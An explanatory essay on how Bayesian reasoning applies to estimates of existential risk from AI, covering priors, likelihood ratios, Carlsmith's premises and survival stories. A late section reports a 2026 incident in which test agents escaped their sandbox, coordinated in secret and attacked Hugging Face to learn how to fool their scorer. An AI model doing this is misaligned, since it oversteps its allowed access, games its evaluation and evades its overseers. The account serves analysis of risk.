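# Probabilities for existential risk from AI: how evidence moves them, why they stay between 0 and 1, and how they guide action

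## What a probability of AI catastrophe means

A probability of existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence, informally called p(doom), is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes that advanced AI will kill all humans or permanently ruin their prospects. No experiment can produce this number, and the estimates published by researchers, public officials and professional forecasters differ by orders of magnitude. People who take these estimates seriously usually reason as Bayesians: they start with a probability, revise it as evidence comes in, and use the result to guide what they do.

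In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that an estimated 10% risk of AI catastrophe over a few decades would be high enough to make the matter a top priority for society. But they think no such estimate is reliable enough to justify that priority.

### The event and the date

Writers on AI risk call a catastrophe existential if humanity could never recover from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" for risks that either eliminate humanity or permanently prevent civilisation from reaching what it might otherwise have achieved. The existential risks it lists for AI are direct extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced systems,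 and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Disempowered people may go on living, perhaps in large numbers, but they no longer control their collective future and cannot regain that control.

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on which event counts as the catastrophe. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the writer Scott Alexander gives 20% as his own probability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. He reports in the same essay that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability of AI causing a "global catastrophe" at 20%. The two men may still disagree about the risk of extinction. Someone who gives 20% to a global catastrophe, and thinks one in four such catastrophes would end in extinction, gives extinction only 5%.

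Dates matter as much. If, for illustration, the risk were a constant 0.5% a year from 2026, it would come to about 5% over ten years and about 31% by 2100, and a person could quote either figure in good faith. A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another ambiguity. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids without considering human defences, but AI doesn't exist without human activity, so anyone estimating its risk has to assume something about how much care developers will take. The same 5% estimate describes quite different situations depending on whether the person giving it assumes strenuous safety work or none.

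### Frequency and degree of belief

If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the probability of drawing a white ball is 40%, which anyone can check by drawing many times and counting. On the frequency interpretation, the probability of an event is just the share of similar cases in which it happens. Statisticians call that set of similar cases the reference class.

Defining probability as frequency is difficult when there is only one case. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Some frequentists have replaced the actual tosses with an imaginary infinite series. Richard von Mises, the most uncompromising of them, held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*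 points out that on his theory the phrase has no meaning for any finite number of people, even a million, since he defined probability only for infinite sequences.

The other interpretation takes a probability to be a degree of belief, or credence. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter explains the difference with a coin. He asks an audience for the probability of heads before he tosses, and they answer 50–50. He then tosses the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and then repeat 50–50. Their second answer is a credence, because the outcome is already settled and they just don't know what it is. Spiegelhalter thinks almost all probabilities outside dice, lotteries, gas molecules and genetic inheritance, including those in weather, economics and risk analysis, express somebody's judgement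 rather than estimate a true value in the world.

A p(doom) can only be a credence. There is no urn of civilisations that built advanced AI.

### Betting odds and coherence

Philosophers have long used betting to turn "fairly confident" into a number. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit of money if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone whose fair price for a $1 ticket is 20 cents has a probability of 0.2. Odds express the same opinion as the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, which here is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4.

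Betting also provides an argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. They therefore consider 51 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.02, exactly one pays out, so they lose two cents whether the claim is true or false. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

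The bookmaker can exploit less obvious mistakes in the same way. Suppose someone gives 0.10 to human extinction from AI by 2100, 0.10 to permanent disempowerment without extinction by the same date, and 0.15 to "one or the other". The bookmaker sells this person a ticket on each separate outcome, for a total of 20 cents, and buys a ticket on the combined outcome from them for 15 cents. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the person loses five cents. Because the two outcomes can't both happen, their credences should have added up to the combined one.

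Credences that obey the axioms of probability are called coherent. If someone's betting prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee them a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved this converse of de Finetti's theorem in 1955.

Philosophers dispute how much this proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent person can decline to bet, and that reversing every bet would give the same person a guaranteed gain. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who had the idea before de Finetti published it, objected to the incoherent person's choices rather than the guaranteed loss. Those choices would depend on how the options were presented, which he called absurd. James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve money. He showed that, on any measure of accuracy meeting certain conditions,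 a person with incoherent credences could get closer to the truth by adopting coherent ones, whatever the facts turn out to be.

Coherence, though, only requires a person's credences to be consistent with one another, whether or not they fit the world. Two people can assign the same catastrophe probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9 and both be coherent.

### Bayes' theorem

Evidence enters through a second rule, conditionalisation. On learning some piece of evidence E, and nothing more, a person should adopt as their new credence in a hypothesis H the credence they previously had in H on the supposition that E was true. Bayes' theorem calculates that quantity:

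P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)]

P(H) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not-H) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence in H after seeing E.

Breast cancer screening is a good example because every number in the calculation can be counted. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of women of whom 1% have the disease. A mammogram correctly flags 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. If a woman tests positive, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that she has cancer as 0.01 × 0.90 divided by (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09), which is about 9%.

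Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 women who test positive, or about 9%, have cancer, though many people expect a figure nearer 90%. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students two problems of this type, neither of them medical. Only about a third solved the one stated in probabilities, while 68% solved the one stated in counts.

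The theorem is easier to use in its odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* summarises as prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds:

P(H | E) ÷ P(not-H | E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not-H)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For the mammogram it is 90% over 9%, exactly 10. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, which is again about 9%. (On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, and probabilities of 0 and 1 lie infinitely far away.)

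The odds form separates what the test contributes from what the starting point contributes. In a group where 10% of women had the disease, the same test result would move the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%. This is almost six times the earlier probability, only because the disease is more common in this group.

The same arithmetic applies to AI catastrophe, but nobody has counted cases to get the inputs. The prior is a judgement, and the estimate of how much more likely a given piece of AI misbehaviour would be in a world heading for disaster than in one that is not is usually a judgement too.

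### Why the claim is hard to test

We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities only across many forecasts. If it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. Probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI cannot be checked this way, because the catastrophe can happen at most once and a single outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0 or 1. A forecaster might point to a good record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the skill carries over. They argue that if someone with a fine record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, the record would be no reason to believe it.

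Forecasts of AI catastrophe often extend as far as 2100, and people must decide what to do about AI long before then. Even waiting until the end would reveal little about which forecast was better. If one forecaster gives a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2100, another gives 0.01%, and no catastrophe happens, the first had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.9999. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1 in favour of the second forecaster, so 75 years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

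Only survivors could check a forecast of extinction against the outcome, so anyone who checks it will find that extinction did not happen. Disempowerment, by contrast, could leave survivors who know what happened, but they would learn it too late to use it. Grey and Segerie make the related point that existential risks, by definition, rule out learning from failure.

Someone who bets that AI will end the world could not use the winnings. The same problem applied to a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. The parties to such a bet could reverse the order of payment, with the doubter handing over money now and the believer returning a larger sum if the world still exists at the agreed date. But the terms would then reflect the borrower's impatience and the lender's fear of default as well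 as their opinions about AI. Credence can still be defined through betting, because Colin Howson and Peter Urbach ask only what price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place. However, probabilities of AI catastrophe lack the discipline of real betting, in which people with bad probabilities lose money to people with better ones.

### Whether a unique event has a probability at all

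Some people conclude that AI catastrophe isn't the kind of thing that has a probability. Alexander, who has argued with them for years, summarizes their objection: anyone who put the chance of people landing on Mars before 2050 at exactly 45.11782% would sound ridiculous, and it isn't obvious why 45% is any better.

Part of his answer is that percentages distinguish between cases that words like "very unlikely" group together. If a team of engineers judges a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", their listeners learn something useful but not much, because reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely. A historical example offers some support for this. Spiegelhalter recounts that in 1961 American military chiefs gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, which became "a fair chance" in the report that reached President Kennedy. The landing at the Bay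 of Pigs went ahead and failed.

A second argument answers the complaint that people who give a probability claim knowledge they lack. Alexander asks for the probability of heads for a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process whose two outcomes a stranger has randomly labelled "heads" and "tails". The answer is 50% in all three cases, though we know far more about the fair coin than about the unidentified process. A probability expresses how likely an outcome is, and how much thought and evidence went into the estimate is a separate question.

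Alexander's best argument is that probabilities for unique events can be accurate and useful. Samotsvety, a team of highly rated forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a particular president will be impeached. Things to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on its numbers would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. If a critic refuses to call such a number a probability, Alexander recommends calling it a "shmrobability" and treating it exactly like a probability.

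This seems right, and it is enough to defeat the claim that uniqueness alone rules out a useful number. But the argument is weaker for AI, because the 17% is credible thanks to a long record of scored forecasts, and p(doom) has no comparable record. Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about politics or Mars, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

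Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him only on that point. They "largely agree" with his defence of probabilities for unique events, do not object in principle to giving them, and are content for academics and private companies to do so. Their objection is empirical and concerns governments. A state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and in their view nobody can justify these figures, because there are no similar past cases to count, no theory like the one astronomers use to calculate the danger from asteroids, and no way to tell which forecasters are good at this.

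Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers communicate as well as Alexander supposes. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using the term. Without the number, though, nobody would have discovered how differently she used it. Still, the example shows that a listener can take in the percentage and miss the evidence behind it, or the lack of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence along with the figure, which for a Bayesian means the prior and the likelihood ratios.

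## Where the starting probability comes from

Bayes' theorem turns one probability into another, so somebody has to supply the first one. In the breast cancer example, the prior came from counting how many women have the disease. People who want a prior for AI catastrophe have tried counting past cases that seem similar, splitting the catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, and arguing that one outcome is the default without evidence to the contrary. Each method depends heavily on the judgement of the person using it.

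### Reference classes

To set a prior for a driver's chance of crashing, an insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed, then adjusts the figure for anything unusual about this driver. Even here, choosing the reference class (which drivers count as similar) takes judgement, but the choice makes little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, a small enough difference for insurance.

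The choice matters more in politics. In 2015, when Greece seemed about to leave the eurozone, no country had ever left it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, pointed out that a Greek exit still belonged to several classes, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. A forecaster who counted past cases would get a different frequency from each class.

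People have based starting probabilities for AI risk on the extinction of animal species, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. If a typical mammal species lasted about a million years, the chance that it would die out between 2026 and 2100 would be about 0.007%. But none of those species built a machine more capable than itself. The industrial revolution is a single case, or one of two if we add the invention of farming. Humanity survived both, but this is weak evidence of safety, because even if each transformation carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, humanity would survive two of them 64% of the time. Fatal accidents are far more numerous, but none has come close to killing everyone, so anyone who uses them has to extrapolate far beyond the record.

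Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these classes whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. They admit that other forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

A forecaster can also classify the warning instead of the event. A sceptic may group warnings about AI with the many failed prophecies of the end of the world, which would suggest a prior near zero. Someone more worried may group them with warnings by leading scientists that their own field could cause human extinction. That class is tiny, and warnings about nuclear weapons may be its only other clear members.

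### Laplace's rule of succession

An event that has never happened has a past frequency of zero, but zero is a poor prior for something that might happen. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula that avoids it. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of producing the event, and that before any trials all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the event has occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it will occur in the next one is then:

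(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For an event never seen in n trials, the probability that it occurs in the next trial is 1 ÷ (n + 2). If p is the unknown chance of the event in each trial, the probability of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1 ÷ (n + 1) over all values of p. The probability of n trials without the event followed by one with it is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1 ÷ [(n + 1)(n + 2)]. Dividing the second average by the first gives 1 ÷ (n + 2). By the same reasoning, the probability of at least one occurrence in the next m trials is m ÷ (n + m + 1).

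Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. If the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds that it will rise tomorrow are about 1.8 million to 1. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. The rule is meant for someone who knows only the count and that the event is possible.

The answer for AI depends almost entirely on what we count as a trial. The figures below are only illustrations, with round numbers for the age of our species and for the number of world-changing technologies:

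| What counts as a trial | Trials so far without catastrophe | Period or trial in question | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of human existence | 300,000 | The 74 years to 2100 | 0.02% |
| The introduction of a world-changing technology | 20 | The next one | 4.5% |
| The creation of an AI system more capable than all of humanity | 0 | The first one | 50% |
| A year since AI became a research field in 1956 | 70 | The 74 years to 2100 | 51% |

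The arithmetic in every row is correct. The rows differ because the rule treats all trials as alike, and nobody knows which past trials are like the future ones. The AI programs of 1960 could not have overpowered anyone, so that year of safety says little about the systems of 2060. (Years of survival are awkward evidence in any case, since nobody would have been around to count them if humanity had died out.)

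The probability also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Laplace's formula assumes two outcomes and adds 2 to the number of trials, while its extension to k outcomes adds k. If extinction, permanent disempowerment and survival are three separate outcomes, then after 20 harmless technologies the probability that the next one will cause extinction or disempowerment is 2 ÷ 23, or 8.7%. This is almost twice the figure in the table, with the same evidence. The rule therefore starts from a prior, the assumption that all chances are equally likely, rather than producing one from ignorance. With few or no trials, that assumption largely determines the result.

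### Carlsmith's six premises

When an event has no useful frequency, forecasters often split it into steps. They estimate the probability of the first step, then of each later step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities together. Carlsmith (2021) used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, to estimate the probability that AI systems that seek power against human wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

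The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what they would gain by having power over people. Each credence in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
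|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
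| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is the report's original estimate of about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to over 10%.

He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work that seems to require planning. He gives the third only a 40% chance of being true because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before deployment, and because an AI that successfully pretends to be safe needs a fairly particular set of motives. He doubts the fifth because there is a large gap between $1 trillion of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human control, and people might respond to the damage in time.

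This makes disagreement easier to locate. A reader who was certain of the first two premises and accepted the other four credences would arrive at 9.9%. Another might accept everything except the fifth premise, and the two could then discuss the specific premises on which they differ.

But Carlsmith says repeatedly that the figure is uncertain. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The figure is also a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because one could occur even if some of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

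### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other side. These three philosophers ask how humanity might survive, and they find four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
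- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of four numbers, each the chance that one story fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Someone who gives each story a 10% chance of working gets 66%, and someone who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. A ninefold difference in confidence about each story thus produces a 6,561-fold difference in the probability of destruction.

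Cappelen and colleagues think extreme optimism is unreasonable. If there is an 80% chance of a plateau of one kind or the other, alignment or oversight would have to work at least 75% of the time in the remaining cases to keep the total risk below 5%. They see serious obstacles to both, because powerful systems and humans would compete for resources, and any method of oversight depends on people and switches that sometimes fail.

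Cappelen and colleagues' figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they look ahead a few thousand years, while he stopped at 2070. They rely on this long horizon in replying to a critic, pointing out that over thousands of years even nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. A small yearly risk adds up over such a period, so someone could agree with them about the long run and still give a low probability for this century.

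The philosophers start from survival, but in their calculation, as in Carlsmith's, destruction still requires several things to happen together. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could be involved in killing everyone by who intended it: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system, or nobody. Humanity has to prevent all five, so here survival requires several successes. They present these outcomes as possibilities that people can work to avoid, not as inevitable.

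Someone with no opinion who answers every question with 50% would get a 1.6% probability of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% from the four survival stories. If they instead gave humanity an even chance of preventing each of the five kinds of extinction, assuming it had prevented the earlier ones, they would get a 97% probability of extinction. The result depends entirely on how the question is divided up.

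### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long considered catastrophe very likely, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making something look improbable by listing many steps towards it. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination might fail. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three-part diagnosis.

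When people multiply the probabilities of several steps, they forget that each probability must assume the earlier steps have happened, or they don't adjust enough for this. Suppose a burglar has to get through three locked doors and has a 50% chance of opening each. If one key fits all three, his chance of getting through is 50%, not the 12.5% he would have if the locks were independent, because once the first door opens the others will too. Similarly, if AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, the people in charge are probably less competent, or the systems more capable, than we now suppose, which makes total human disempowerment more likely than it seems now.

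People also treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra step lowers the total. If the right probability for a six-step event is 50%, the steps must average about 89%. Someone who cautiously gives each step 70% gets 12%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps.

Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. (Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.) Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had said so in a footnote. He said he had also looked for alternative routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. He denied being a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what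 probability would persuade him to sign up. He conceded that it's very hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen. He also had to correct his first attempt, in which the leftover categories for failure "for other reasons" added up to 75%.

He also defended the method in general. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each step, and in his experience these estimates are much better than direct guesses at the total. The defence is fair, but a business can measure each share and find out the total within weeks, which nobody can do for Carlsmith's premises.

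The probability that several things all happen always equals the product of the properly conditional probabilities, so any error must lie in the numbers or the list of steps rather than in the multiplication. Even so, the June 2023 post *Multiple stages of fallacy* makes the stronger claim that this method gives answers that are systematically too low for events such as an AI takeover. Its author was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct.

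The opposite mistake is also possible. In *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a writer who uses the name TFD points out that somebody who wants an event to look likely can list many separate routes to it, slightly overestimate the probability of each, and add them up. TFD rarely sees anyone do the sum explicitly. People more often call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, and leave the listener to overestimate the overall probability.

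Carlsmith tried to guard against the fallacy by restating his argument in two ways. One version had three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The other was a series of ways things could go well. But he had deliberately made the versions agree and was used to thinking with the original six premises, so he didn't expect this to remove much bias. A better check would be to have people who had never seen the original estimate work through different versions. Carlsmith also warns that using fewer premises doesn't solve the problem, because a single premise can contain several unstated conditions that must all hold.

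### Simplicity and the burden of proof

Many people start with a view about which outcome is normal and ask the other side for evidence, without ever counting cases or multiplying the probabilities of steps.

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. Carlsmith felt that his own argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Simplicity therefore gives sceptics a reason to doubt each detailed story of AI catastrophe. It doesn't show that catastrophe is improbable, because the probability of catastrophe is the total over all such stories, including those nobody has thought of.

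Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, made the preference for simplicity exact in the 1960s. In his method, each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the observations, and its prior halves for every extra bit of length. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. "Humanity survives" and "AI destroys humanity" are also not single hypotheses of this kind, because each covers an enormous number of different futures.

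Pessimists also use simplicity, but they regard the good outcome as the specific one. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) appeal to an "Anna Karenina principle", named after the novel in which Tolstoy wrote that all happy families are alike. They argue that there is only one way to specify the right goals for an AI and many ways to get them wrong. They add that a highly intelligent AI could have any goal, and that almost any open-ended goal would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Once such an AI has taken control, nobody can correct a mistake. On this view, catastrophe will happen unless people do something difficult, so optimists are making an extraordinary claim.

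The weakness in this argument is the step from the number of possible goals to their probability. Far more aeroplane designs would crash than fly, yet most flights land safely because engineers don't choose designs at random. Training isn't a random choice either. A vast number of mathematical functions fit a neural network's training data and give nonsense on anything new, but trained networks often do well on new examples. We can't infer from this that a system more capable than its makers would have acceptable goals. That depends on how training works, which we can't learn by counting possible goals.

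The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Hawthorne and his co-authors openly put it on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticising other people's scenarios. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on their paper, endorses this reversal of the usual starting assumption that humanity will survive. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who call for restrictions based on high estimates, who, in their view, must defend those estimates, including against the charge that they are biased upwards.

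Neither rule supplies a prior. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent even if the judge knows that most defendants in that court are guilty. The presumption determines who must produce evidence and who wins if there isn't enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is reasonable for governments, and someone could follow it while believing that the risk is 20%.

### Asteroids, and refusing to give a number

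A forecaster could convince a skeptic by citing past cases or a theory they both accept, but Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for existential risk from AI. They say that without either, a subjective probability is a guess that the forecaster avoids having to explain.

They contrast AI with asteroids. No one has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Astronomers can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. Using physics, data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions, scientists can also calculate how much energy an impact would need to raise enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and make agriculture collapse worldwide. Together, the two results give a probability of such an impact.

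Neither part of this calculation has an equivalent for AI. The main unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it, and no physical law connects small AI accidents to large ones. Some researchers have estimated when AI could match humans by assuming it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far weaker than the ones astronomers make, and even if the date were correct, we would not know whether people will lose control of the AI.

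This is a strong argument against treating 5% as a measurement, but a weaker one against having any number at all. Some people refuse to forecast so far ahead. Carlsmith replies that our actions "will often express 'bets'" about the future whether or not we make explicit forecasts. Suppose a government can pay $1 billion for a precaution that would certainly prevent a loss it values at $1 trillion. If it cares only about expected cost, turning the precaution down makes sense only if it puts the probability of the loss below 0.1%. A government that turns it down is therefore acting on a prior, even if no official has written one down.

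A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point against them. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, and the commenter asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor can partly avoid this problem by favouring policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. But that doesn't help with an expensive measure whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, because a government must still decide whether to adopt it.

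People's actions reveal their priors only roughly. A government may reject a precaution because it thinks the danger is small, because it doubts that the precaution would work, or because it cares little about the distant future. Even in the simple case above, we learn only that its probability is below 0.1%. Carlsmith's reply shows that people who refuse to give a number still have a prior, but it gives us no reason to prefer 5% to 0.05%.

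## How a piece of evidence moves the probability

People with very different priors can still agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, because its strength is the likelihood ratio, which each person multiplies by their own prior odds.

### One update from start to finish

Let H be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and not-H the claim that it won't. Suppose an AI company announces that one of its systems tried to copy itself onto an outsider's computer. (The announcement and all the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

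The person doing the update estimates a 60% probability of such an announcement if H is true. They estimate a 30% probability if H is false, since careless engineering could lead to the same announcement in a world where everything turns out well. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 30, or 2.

If their prior was 10%, their odds were 1 to 9, and multiplying by 2 gives 2 to 9. To turn the odds back into a probability, they divide the first number by the sum of both, which gives 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%. If they had given the announcement only a 6% chance under not-H, the ratio would have been 10 instead of 2. The table applies both ratios to three priors.

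| Prior | Posterior after evidence with a ratio of 2 | Posterior after evidence with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% |

Ratios below 1 lower the probability: a ratio of 0.5 takes 10% down to 5.3%.

Only the ratio matters, so probabilities of 0.6% and 0.3% would have had the same effect as 60% and 30%. A very surprising event can therefore be weak evidence if it was about equally unlikely under both hypotheses. The probability under not-H also limits the ratio. If someone gives the announcement a 30% chance in a world without catastrophe, the ratio can't exceed about 3.3, because the probability under H can't exceed 100%.

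### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not solve as instructed. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some recognised that this was outside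 their assignment and took part anyway.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot", but it contains reassuring details. OpenAI had run the tests without the full protections it uses in its products. In a test it designed afterwards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions. Some agents refused to join in. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

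Many people who expect AI to turn out safe could have predicted something like this. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares the most worrying incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts or airbags. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) blames human failures at OpenAI and inadequate safeguards, and objects to describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy. On either reading, a company that gives persistent agents impossible tasks and weak safeguards should expect trouble, even if AI ultimately turns out safe.

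A person who agrees might give such an incident a 50% chance by late 2026 if no catastrophe is coming, and 75% if one is. They wouldn't go much higher than 75%, because an AI able to take over might avoid giving any warning. The ratio is 1.5, which moves a 10% prior to 14%. Another person might have believed that training would reliably keep agents within their instructions unless AI was on course for catastrophe. If they gave the incident only a 10% chance if no catastrophe is coming, and the same 75% if one is, their ratio is 7.5 and their 10% prior becomes 45%. Both are reasoning correctly from what they expected. But a person who wrote no forecast before July can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected the incident.

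Scott Alexander expected something like the Hugging Face attack. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he calls it "the most bog-standard possible expectation" for anyone who had read the literature on AI risk, and finds it hard to understand people who changed their minds because of it. Bayes' theorem limits how much an expected event can raise a probability. The posterior can't exceed the prior divided by the probability the person had given to the evidence overall. Someone who was 90% sure that such an incident would happen can raise a 10% credence to at most about 11%.

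People's response to the attack was evidence too. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought this letter improved humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points, and Alexander agreed. A person could therefore become more worried because of the attack and less worried because of the letter, and end up about as worried as before.

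### The study of automated alignment researchers

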